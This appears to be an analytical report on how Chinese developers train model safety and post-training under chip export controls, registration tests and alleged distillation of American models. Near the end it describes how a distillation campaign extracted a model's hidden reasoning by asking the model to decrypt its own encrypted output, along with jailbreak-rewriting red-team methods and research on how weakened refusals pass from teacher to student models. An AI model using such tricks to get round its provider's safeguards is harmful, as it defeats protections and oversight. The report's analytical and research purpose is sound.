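A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and fix mistakes quickly. Many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without those filters. The developer cannot recall the copies, so any remaining protection has to come from the model's training.

Users can also undo thorough safety training. TC260 warns that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. If a little fine-tuning can remove refusals, an expensive training run gives a developer less lasting protection, and a cheap one may seem good enough.

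The developer also earns little from this work. Downloads bring in no money directly, though some users later pay for hosting or support. Users choose between models largely by their scores in coding, mathematics and agent tasks. Someone harmed by a modified copy is unlikely to be a customer. Refusals can also put users off. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote open weights partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify the models for defensive work. Those teams would have little use for a model that refused to discuss security flaws.

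DeepSeek-R1's training fits this view because it included far more reasoning problems than questions about harmlessness. But reasoning is also harder to teach, so the imbalance does not show how DeepSeek would have trained the model for different customers. Financial accounts that separated safety spending from other spending would be better evidence, but developers seldom publish them.

Registration gives developers some reason not to neglect alignment. Publishing a model's parameters without running a service may fall outside the Interim Measures, but a Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on the model has to register the chatbot. The 2024 document also limited such companies to foundation models that were already on file. A developer that wants Chinese businesses to adopt its model therefore needs one that can pass the question tests. It has no such reason to go beyond what users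 abroad ask for.

### Whether rules also choose the method

Someone who thinks chips matter more can accept nearly all of this and still argue that rules only set the goal. A law can require a model to refuse 95% of certain questions, but SFT, DPO and online RL can all train it to do so, and a developer short of chips will choose the method that needs the least compute.

For refusals, the reply is weak. A company that can pre-train its own model has enough compute to train refusals online or offline, so its choice probably depends more on the pass mark and on how much effort its engineers want to make. A small company with eight borrowed chips might choose differently. The reply would also be much stronger if China began to test agents, because their safety training needs long rollouts.

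Chinese subsidies complicate the argument because they influence which chips a developer uses. Sun describes a development zone in Beijing that refunds 40% of a company's computing costs on Chinese chips and 30% on others, so the company pays 60 yuan or 70 yuan for every 100 yuan of computing. Chinese chips are therefore cheaper after the refund if the same job costs less than about 17% more on them before it. The extra cost may be below that threshold for SFT, for which engineers have made Huawei's chips fairly efficient, but above it for online RL, for which the software is weaker. A subsidy could push a developer towards offline training without any official intending it.

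Sun argues that export controls strengthen this system, because companies that cannot buy foreign chips depend more on subsidised Chinese ones and so have more reason to follow the state's priorities. (Sun calls this "alignment", meaning the political alignment of companies, not the alignment of AI models.) If so, chip limits and Chinese policy work together, and it is hard to tell how much each affects a developer's choice.

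The November 2026 rental rule could help separate the effect of chip supply from the effect of rules. By mid-February 2027, some Chinese developers may lose the advanced chips they rent abroad, while others keep Nvidia chips they own. If the registration tests stay the same and only the first group moves its refusal training from online to offline methods, chip supply is determining the method. If neither group changes until China introduces new tests, and then both do, the rules matter more. A cut in online RL for mathematics would not help distinguish the two effects, because no Chinese registration test depends on it.

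## Training methods and budgets in Chinese technical reports

Chinese developers often publish accounts of how they trained their models, so the first two views can be checked against what companies did. These accounts mostly show developers moving away from DPO as chips became harder to buy, the reverse of what would be expected if scarcity favoured offline methods. In 2024 several leading developers combined DPO with some form of online training, and by 2025 most of them relied on online RL. DeepSeek's post-training budget grew from about 0.2% of the cost of pre-training to more than 10% within a year. However, only a small part of this post-training concerned harmlessness.

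### Seven models from DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek and Alibaba have each published a long series of detailed reports. The table covers four DeepSeek models and three Alibaba models. Alibaba described its models in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

| Model and date of report | Chips named | Offline training | Online training | Safety training described | Post-training budget |
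|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, July 2024 | None | SFT, then DPO on fixed pairs | DPO on new answers | Examples built from written principles | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | H800 | SFT | GRPO | The model judges its own answers using written principles | 5,000 H800-hours |
| Qwen2.5, December 2024 | None | SFT, then DPO for maths, code, logic and following instructions | GRPO | Harmlessness and lack of bias among the goals of GRPO | Not given |
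| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | H800; A100 for preparation | SFT | GRPO | Safety reward model, used late in training | 147,000 H800-hours, including R1-Zero |
| Qwen3, May 2025 | None | SFT | GRPO | Final stage of RL on general tasks | Relative figure for small models only |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | H800, for serving users | SFT on specialists' answers | GRPO | "Human alignment", mixed with reasoning and agent tasks | More than 10% of pre-training cost |
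| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | Nvidia and Ascend, for tests | SFT | GRPO for specialists, then on-policy distillation | No separate account | Not given |

All seven models had some online training. Only the two Qwen models from 2024 were trained with DPO, and both also learned from newly generated answers.

### From DPO to online RL

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, five months before the United States restricted the H800. Chinese developers would therefore have started using DPO around that time even without a chip shortage, as developers elsewhere did. The February 2025 survey *LLM Post-Training* lists the alignment methods of dozens of models. Its individual rows are unreliable, but it lists DPO for many American developers with plenty of chips as well as for Chinese ones.

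Alibaba's models show the change most clearly. The company used PPO for its first Qwen models in 2023, and when it announced Qwen1.5 in February 2024 it named both PPO and DPO. For Qwen2, released that summer, it used DPO in two stages. The model first trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. It then generated several answers to each question, a reward model selected the best and the worst, and the model trained on that pair before generating more. Without PPO, Alibaba no longer needed a critic, but the second stage still used rollouts.

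01.AI, a Beijing company, used nearly the same method. Its *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes offline DPO followed by two rounds in which the newest model wrote 16 answers to each question and a reward model chose a pair. To save memory, the company calculated the frozen reference model's probabilities before each round and stored them, so that model did not have to stay on the chips during training. It also saved memory by processing the question only once for both answers in a pair. If the question and each answer are 1,000 tokens long, this cuts the total from 4,000 tokens to 3,000.

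These savings are consistent with a company conserving compute, but they reduced the compute DPO needed without making it offline. Yi-Lightning generated twice as many answers per question as Qwen2.5 did with GRPO, and trained on only two of them. Counting every model "trained with DPO" as evidence for the first view would misclassify Yi-Lightning and Qwen2.

DeepSeek moved to GRPO earlier than Alibaba. It tried the method on a maths model in early 2024, then used it for its general-purpose model V2 that May and later for V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the RL prompts for V3 covered writing, role-playing and question answering as well as maths and programming. DeepSeek was therefore using online RL to train everyday behaviour before it became known for reasoning models.

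### Why Qwen2.5 used both

For Qwen2.5, Alibaba used offline DPO for mathematics, programming, logic and instruction following, and online GRPO for goals such as truthfulness, helpfulness, harmlessness and lack of bias. Qwen2.5 is the best test of the prediction that harmlessness training should go offline before reasoning training when rollouts are scarce, and Alibaba did the reverse.

For the offline stage, a version of the model already trained with SFT wrote new answers to a set of questions. Programs checked the answers by running code or comparing results with known solutions, and people reviewed some of the material. This gave about 150,000 pairs, each with a preferred answer that had passed and a rejected answer that had failed. In the online stage, the model wrote eight answers to each question and a reward model scored them. Alibaba started with the questions whose answers differed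 most in score, to avoid wasting rollouts on groups of answers from which the model would learn nothing.

Alibaba split the training this way because its reward model could detect small differences in tone or safety but was poor at judging whether a proof or a program was right. Software could check those answers in advance, so offline training suited them.

The saving in compute would also have been too small to matter much. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, DPO on 150,000 pairs would take about 120 H100-hours for a 72-billion-parameter model, and GRPO on the same questions would take about 1,700. Pre-training a model of that size on Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens would take roughly 5.5 million H100-hours, so choosing DPO saved Alibaba about 0.03% of the pre-training compute. Longer answers would increase the saving, but it would still be small for a company able to pre-train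 the model.

Compute did affect how Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Turbo, a version that can process up to a million tokens at once. Alibaba gave it SFT examples of up to 262,144 tokens but limited RL to short instructions. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* explains that RL on long inputs takes a lot of compute and that few reward models can judge the results. This is the clearest case in these reports of a developer relying on an offline method partly because online RL needed too much compute. It supports the first view's prediction that the effect should be strongest where rollouts are long. However, Alibaba found that RL on short instructions also improved the model's behavior on long ones, so skipping RL on long inputs may have made little difference.

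### When online RL became the norm

Online RL became standard for leading Chinese models in early 2025. In January, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot AI published its report on Kimi k1.5 within days of each other. Both models had learned to reason through online RL without a critic. Two months earlier, Tencent had described aligning Hunyuan-Large with a version of DPO that mixed fixed preference pairs with newly generated ones.

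*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, includes two projects that preferred PPO to GRPO. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, found PPO stable with its λ setting raised to 1. The other, Logic-RL, compared three online methods and got its worst results from GRPO. Xiaomi used a modified GRPO for its 7-billion-parameter model MiMo. All of these methods are online and need compute for rollouts, so the teams differed over whether to use additional compute for a critic.

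Most other large Chinese developers had described online RL by the end of that summer. MiniMax used it for M1 in June, Moonshot AI for Kimi K2 in July and Z.ai for GLM-4.5 in August. Baidu kept PPO for ERNIE 4.5 and added a loss based on preference pairs. Huawei ran online RL for Pangu Embedded on its own Ascend chips.

For Qwen3, Alibaba used GRPO on 3,995 problems whose answers a program could check. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, raised its score on a mathematics competition from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 training steps. Alibaba used large batches and many answers per problem but did not publish either number, so readers cannot convert the 170 steps into chip-hours.

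In June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-like guide, called GRPO the dominant choice for training reasoning models. *WildTrace* (2026), an October 2026 paper on detecting what data a model trained on, still lists DPO, alongside SFT and RL, as one of the three usual methods after pre-training. Developers seem to have added online RL to their recipes more than they have replaced offline training with it.

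### What the published budgets include

Few Chinese developers publish what they spend on post-training. The figures below assume that an H800 rents for about $2 an hour, so they are estimates of the chip time's rental value, which may differ from what developers paid.

| Work | H800-hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3: all post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero: RL | 101,000 | $202,000 |
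| DeepSeek-R1: creating SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| MiniMax-M1: RL | About 258,000 | $534,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2: all post-training | Probably more than 266,000 | Probably more than $530,000 |

The V3 figure is the least complete because it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. Before that run, DeepSeek used SFT and RL to build expert models in areas such as coding and mathematics, then used those models to generate training examples for V3. It also used an internal version of R1 to generate worked solutions. Five thousand GPU hours looks far too little to include all of this. V3's reported post-training used 0.19% as many GPU hours as its pre-training, but the true share must have been higher.

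DeepSeek published R1's costs in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. The widely quoted total of $294,000 covers both R1 and R1-Zero, an experiment in teaching reasoning through RL without SFT. R1-Zero accounts for more than two-thirds of the total and was trained on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. R1 used the same number of chips for about 80 hours. DeepSeek also describes this as "about 4 days", but four full days would be 96 hours and add about $16,000.

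The $294,000 total excludes the pre-training of V3, the base model for both, whose full training DeepSeek valued at $5.6 million, and preparatory experiments on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek does not list separate costs for reward models, the smaller models it trained on R1's answers, or the people who checked and rewrote examples. Failed runs do not appear either. A company with no base model and no experience would need many times $294,000 to repeat the work.

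R1's training took little compute partly because DeepSeek did not generate new answers for every update. The model generated 8,192 answers at a time, which were split into 16 batches of 512, so the answers in the last batch came from a version of the model that was 15 updates old. Lanchantin and colleagues later found that delays of this length did little harm in smaller models. Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on somewhat outdated answers to get more use out of each one. Both companies saved compute on online RL without switching to offline methods, as the second view predicts.

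MiniMax said that M1's RL took three weeks on 512 H800s, or about 258,000 chip-hours. That is about 1.8 times the total DeepSeek listed for R1 and R1-Zero together. The $534,700 MiniMax reported covers only the RL stage, not the pre-training, further training on text, and SFT that came before it.

For V3.2, DeepSeek reported only that its compute budget for post-training was more than 10% of that for pre-training, and did not say what it counted as pre-training. V3.2 inherits V3's architecture and size, and V3's pre-training took 2.66 million H800-hours, so 10% would be at least 266,000 hours. The pre-training total could be higher because DeepSeek trained V3.2 on another 946 billion tokens to introduce a new attention mechanism, which would take about 170,000 hours at V3's speed. DeepSeek did not say how it divided the post-training budget between SFT, the specialist models and the final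 RL stage.

Alibaba trained Qwen3's small models on the output probabilities of larger ones, which took a tenth of the chip-hours that the full four-stage process would have taken and gave better results. A developer with many model sizes might therefore run online RL only for the largest. Alibaba has published only this comparison, not the total compute it used.

The rise from V3 to V3.2 is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the first view. *DeepSeek-V3.2* states that "open-source models suffer from insufficient computational investment during the post-training phase" and attributes their weak performance on hard tasks to this. A chip shortage could well have caused some of that underinvestment. But DeepSeek responded by putting more compute into online RL while the controls were still in force, and it did so to correct a weakness in ability, not safety.

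### How much of the RL concerned harmlessness

Of these models' reports, only R1's allows an estimate. R1's final RL stage lasted 1,700 steps and used rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400. The RL data contained roughly 158,000 questions, 12,000 of them for harmlessness. If the software drew questions in proportion to their numbers, about 1.8% of the answers in that stage trained the model to be harmless. If the last 400 steps used no reasoning questions, the share would be 3.6%.

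Even 3.6% of the 41,000 H800-hours spent on R1 is only about 1,500 hours, worth $3,000, or 1% of the published total. The true figure is probably lower, because the 41,000 hours cover more than this one stage and answers to everyday questions are short. In R1's SFT data, answers to general questions averaged 1,420 tokens, compared with 6,094 for mathematics. General questions made up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the text.

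DeepSeek had a reason other than cost for stopping at 400 steps. When a model trains for too long against a reward model, it can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In one DeepSeek experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. A more accurate reward model, which depends largely on better data, might have solved this, but more chips would not have.

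The safety reward model took little compute to train. DeepSeek collected 106,000 questions with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Even if every answer had reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, one pass through the data at V3's pre-training speed would have taken about 160 H800-hours. Labelling the answers by hand at a minute each would have taken nearly 1,800 hours, though DeepSeek does not explain how much of the labelling people did. The safety reward model checked R1's reasoning as well as its final answer, while the helpfulness model judged only the final answer.

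A short stage can still change a model's conduct considerably. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's win rate on everyday requests rose during the final RL stage from 62.1% to 87.6% on one test and from 75.6% to 92.3% on another, while its mathematics scores hardly changed. These tests measure what users like rather than whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but the results support the earlier argument that teaching conduct takes far less compute than teaching reasoning.

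DeepSeek and Alibaba also reduced human work by borrowing from constitutional AI, which the American developer Anthropic introduced in 2022. For Qwen2, Alibaba wrote down principles about safety and values, then had a model produce answers that followed them and answers that broke them. Alibaba used these answers as examples to imitate and as preference pairs. DeepSeek had V3 judge its own answers to open-ended questions, taking a vote over several attempts.

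Voting is one of the few steps where more compute improves judgements about safety. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers, V3 was right 87.0% of the time with one attempt and 89.5% with a vote of six. Making six judgements took about six times as much compute as making one and removed about a fifth of the errors. A developer short of chips might use fewer votes, and outsiders couldn't tell from a report that says only that the model judged its own answers.

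DeepSeek disclosed less in later reports. In V3.2's final training stage, it combined human alignment with reasoning and agent tasks because models trained on goals in sequence tend to forget the earlier ones. Combining them may well protect refusals from being eroded by later reasoning training, but it also obscures how much of the training concerned refusals. "Human alignment" could refer mainly to style and helpfulness. Before this stage, DeepSeek trained specialist models in mathematics, programming, logic and three kinds of agent work, and did further training on writing and general questions, but it did not name a specialist in harmlessness.

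DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks for agent training, with the stated goal of teaching the model to follow instructions and cope with unfamiliar situations. The RL for an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, used only reasoning data. *DeepSeek-V4* describes reward models and agent infrastructure at length but has no section on safety, so readers cannot tell whether any of its specialist models learned to refuse dangerous requests.

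Some Chinese developers have been more specific. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI described a process in which one model rewrote risky requests to get around the safeguards, Kimi answered them, and a third model judged the result. Alibaba's goals for Qwen2.5 included avoiding content that could lead to illegal acts and avoiding bias about gender, race, nationality and politics. These goals cover some of the same risks as China's registration tests. That fits the view that rules determine what developers train for, although developers in other countries have similar goals.

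Online RL has therefore grown in China mostly for training reasoning and agents. This growth is evidence against the claim that chip limits left Chinese labs with too little compute for online RL. It is much weaker evidence about whether those limits reduced safety training, because harmlessness training used very little compute in the one case where anyone can estimate it.

### Timing against the controls

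The first view also predicts that a developer will move towards offline methods some months after its chip supply tightens. The reports cannot be used to test this for the October 2022 rule, because Chinese developers had no settled alignment method at the time. ChatGPT appeared almost eight weeks after the rule, and DPO the following May.

After the restrictions of October 2023, DeepSeek adopted GRPO and used it for every main model in the table. Alibaba went from PPO and DPO to a mixture of offline and online DPO, and then to DPO and GRPO. Neither company moved to purely offline training in the following year. Alibaba came closest to the predicted change when it dropped PPO between February and July 2024. This removed the critic and saved memory and computation, so the timing fits the second view, that scarcity leads engineers to leaner online methods. But this is only one change by one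 company, and Alibaba did not link it to chips.

Stocks of older chips would have delayed any effect. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s more than a year after the October 2023 rule stopped Nvidia from selling them freely to China, and Baidu and Moonshot AI still named H800s in their mid-2025 reports. The rule stopped companies from adding to their stocks, so a company that had planned to buy its first large cluster could no longer do so, but one that already had the 512 H800s it needed for RL could carry on as before.

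The licence requirement of April 2025 should have affected online RL more directly, because it covered the H20, which is better suited to generating rollouts than to training on existing text. Qwen3 came out in May, too soon to show a response. MiniMax-M1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 all used online RL when they came out that summer, and by December DeepSeek had raised its post-training budget. But the interruption was short, since Nvidia announced in July that it would receive licences again, and companies with H20s in stock may hardly have been affected.

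DeepSeek's largest change since then was to replace V3.2's final RL stage with on-policy distillation for V4. The American government had loosened its policy in January 2026, when it began to consider applications to export the H200, and DeepSeek made the change later that year. If compute scarcity were pushing the company away from RL, the change should have come after a tightening. On-policy distillation also needs rollouts, so this was not a move to offline training.

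No major Chinese model has yet had time to show an effect of the November 2026 rental rule.

### Other explanations for the record

Developers everywhere took up online RL for reasoning after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. A Chinese company that had stayed with offline methods would have fallen behind its competitors, whatever chips it owned. This global trend could have hidden an effect of the controls, because Chinese developers might have done even more online RL with an unlimited supply of chips. Ruling this out requires comparing them with developers in other countries at the same date, not only with their own past.

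Companies also choose what to publish. A low budget suggests good engineering, so a company that spent $300,000 on post-training has more reason to say so than one that spent $30 million. Published figures are therefore a poor guide to what is typical. Reports seldom mention methods that a team rejected because they cost too much, although such disclosures would be the best evidence for the first view. Alibaba's remark about long inputs is a rare example.

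A company may have used chips that its report doesn't name. For V3.2, DeepSeek mentions H800s only to estimate the cost of serving the model, and the Qwen reports name no training chips. None of the reports in the table states whether the company rented chips abroad. If many companies did, their training recipes between 2023 and 2026 reflect a better chip supply than the export rules alone would suggest, and the absence of a shift to DPO is weaker evidence against the first view.

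However, the two RL projects with published costs can be explained without rented chips. DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M1 each used 512 H800s, a quarter of the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. An H800 computes as fast as an H100, so 512 of them have about two-thirds of the computing power at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence. A site just below that threshold could provide 266,000 H800-hours, the low estimate for all of V3.2's post-training, in about two weeks. Alibaba used more than 3,000 chips in a training run for its coding product Qoder, and the rule is more likely to affect projects of that size.

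## Training on stronger models' answers instead

A developer short of chips can also copy a model that somebody else has already aligned. It sends questions to the stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This method, distillation by SFT, mainly needs fast arithmetic. In 2026, American companies and officials accused several leading Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. The developers allegedly copied mostly skill at reasoning, coding and agent tasks, and experiments suggest that a student model does not reliably learn safe conduct from its teacher.

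### What the answers are worth

The teacher's owner has already paid people to compare answers, trained reward models on the comparisons and run the online RL, including the runs that failed. It has also supplied the compute for exploration. A model learning to solve a hard problem by RL may write hundreds of wrong attempts before a right one, but a student can train directly on the right one.

This estimate uses the earlier example of a 10-billion-parameter model, with 100,000 questions and answers of 1,000 tokens. The Business Times puts the rental price of Nvidia's B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November 2026. The B300 is roughly 2.4 times as fast as an H100, so an H100's worth of computing costs about $3 an hour. The estimate also assumes prices of $25 per million tokens that the stronger model writes and $15 an hour for people who compare one pair of existing answers a minute.

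| Method | H100-hours | Chips | Teacher's answers | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a stronger model's answers | 4 | $13 | $2,500 | – |
| DPO on newly labelled pairs | 11 | $33 | – | $25,000 |
| GRPO with a reward model trained on those labels | 177 | $530 | – | $25,000 |

Buying answers costs about a tenth as much as the alternatives, almost entirely because the developer doesn't have to pay for preference labels. A developer that can use a public preference dataset would pay $33 for DPO, which would make bought answers the most expensive option. Training on bought answers still takes the least chip time, so it suits a company that is short of chips but not money.

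The saving is much larger for reasoning. At the same assumed price, 100,000 worked solutions of 6,000 tokens, about the length of DeepSeek-R1's maths examples, would cost $15,000. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on them would take about 110 H800-hours. DeepSeek valued the chip time for R1 and R1-Zero at $294,000. The comparison makes distillation look better than it is, because a model trained on 100,000 solutions might not match R1, but it explains why a developer would copy reasoning before copying refusals.

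Some useful access to stronger models is not for sale at any price. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, and both Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part for training a student model. Their APIs also don't normally return the probability of every possible token, so a rival cannot use them for the kind of on-policy distillation that DeepSeek does with its own specialist models.

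### What American companies alleged

In a memo sent to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work and of disguising where its requests came from, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google separately described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini models' reasoning.

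Eleven days later, Anthropic published numbers for individual companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives later counts, most of them far higher.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
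|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | No count, but a concealed service reselling access to American models |

The September report also covers Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, the most it has ever measured.

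Not every exchange necessarily became a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, keeping at least some of them for training, and that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. Part of the total therefore served customers, whether or not the companies also trained on it.

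Anthropic alleges that the companies also used Claude for purposes other than generating answers for their models to imitate. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which made it a reward model for RL. Z.ai had it write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi collected data from it for both SFT and RL. If Anthropic is right, these companies used distillation partly as a substitute for online RL and partly as a source of rewards and data for it.

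Only one of the uses Anthropic describes was mainly about how a model should behave. DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic inferred that DeepSeek was using the answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. Chinese registration tests cover this kind of question, so the case fits the view that rules determine what developers train for.

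Moonshot faced two further accusations. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that in July Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 that month. On 30 September, OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives OpenAI's figures of 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July, and 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the campaign.

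OpenAI returned its model's reasoning in encrypted form, and users copied it into a new conversation and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that nobody broke the encryption or accessed stored conversations. Anthropic found the same method in the campaigns it attributed to Moonshot and DeepSeek.

### The replies

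DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when referees for *Nature* reviewed its R1 paper. Its researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had trained on web pages, which would have included some AI-generated text. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, one of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure but thought the denial was plausible, because other laboratories' replications suggested that DeepSeek's training method seemed good enough to work without OpenAI's answers.

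That statement covers one model and one alleged source. American security agencies later dated DeepSeek's distillation to at least late 2024, just before R1 came out, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Even if the date is right, it does not prove that DeepSeek used the answers to train R1.

Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, mocked Kratsios's claim. *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese financial news item from 华尔街见闻, reported that Xia put Fable's release on 1 July and K3's on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before K3. Neither interval is long enough to build such a model from scratch, but fine-tuning an almost finished model on another model's answers can take only days.

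The Chinese government also rejected the accusation and said its AI sector had developed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations.

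The strength of the evidence varies. OpenAI gave no technical grounds for naming Moonshot. Anthropic cited evidence including account metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders cannot check it. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic has long campaigned for export controls. Large-scale extraction by some Chinese developers still seems likely, since several American companies and agencies reported it. How much it improved any particular model is far less certain.

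Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because doing it at scale requires advanced chips. This is doubtful for the training on copied answers. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 1,000 tokens of useful text, training on them once at DeepSeek-V3's pre-training speed would take about 27,000 H800-hours, or 1% of the compute for V3's pre-training. The argument is stronger for the base model, which a developer has to pre-train before training it on another model's answers.

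Copying also saves time and research effort, so companies trying to catch up have a reason to do it even if they have enough chips. Anthropic attributes the largest copying campaign to Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest cloud businesses and probably has more chips than most of its rivals.

### What passes to the student

A model trained on a stronger model's answers can learn to sound well informed while its factual knowledge remains that of its base model. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this kind of training in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the trained models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and that on tasks the training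 data covered poorly, they had closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT.

The effect on refusals is less predictable. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) in several languages by training them on answers from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, yet the newly trained models became less safe than before. The researchers suspect that these models magnified o1-mini's rare mistakes, and that the many training answers close to the line between safe and unsafe also contributed. Earlier work had linked such data to weaker safeguards.

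The choice of teacher also matters. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that when students were trained on teachers' reasoning about safety, their safety varied with the teacher, but not in proportion to the teacher's size or ability. Weak teachers clearly damaged students' general usefulness. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost between 48% and 57% of its score after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. When the researchers drew eight answers to each prompt from a trained student, they found safer ones among them. A developer might therefore recover some safety by generating several answers and choosing the safest, though each request would need more compute.

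A student can also copy a teacher's excessive caution, which varies with how the developer words the prompt. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) reports on-policy distillation with harmful and harmless requests, some of them disguised as jailbreaks. With one prompt template, a teacher from Google's Gemma 3 family refused 32% of harmless requests, while the student refused 10% before distillation, so copying the teacher perfectly would have made the student refuse more of them. With another template, the teacher refused 12% and the student 19.5%, so copying the teacher would have reduced the student's unnecessary refusals.

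A student model need not inherit its teacher's excessive caution. *SafeSteer* (2026) created a teacher by altering a model's internal activity so that it refused almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. It then used a targeted form of on-policy distillation on four different models. The students learned the safety behaviour without refusing the harmless instructions. The technique needs access to the teacher's internal activity and probabilities, so the teacher can be a developer's own model or an open-weight one, but not Claude or GPT.

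A teacher can also pass on traits that aren't visible in its answers. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. They made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely vanished when teacher and student came from different base models. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) extends this work to safety by weakening a teacher's refusals by a controlled amount, to measure how much of the weakness passes to the student.

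Hidden traits are probably a minor concern when a Chinese developer trains on an American model's answers, because the two developers' models have different base models. They matter more when a company trains on its own models' answers. DeepSeek's specialist models and the student that learns from them may well share a base model, and if they do, a flaw in one specialist could spread to the student without any visible sign in the training text.

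Anthropic states that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models trained on its answers without permission, and that such models can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects. It gives no figures for either claim. The first is plausible because a developer who collects Claude's answers to coding tasks will get few refusals, and because some safeguards are separate filters that do not appear in Claude's answers. But that developer can still train the new model to refuse harmful requests.

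A teacher model's refusals can also limit which skills a rival copies. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

### The delays of late 2026

By autumn, American companies had made their models harder to copy. Anthropic replaced Claude's raw reasoning with summaries, trained classifiers to detect extraction and began asking users it found suspicious to prove their identity. OpenAI fixed a bug that had let users move encrypted reasoning between conversations.

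Reuters reported on 26 November (via The Business Times) that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of its unnamed sources blamed part of the delay on better defences against distillation, and said the new American rule on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

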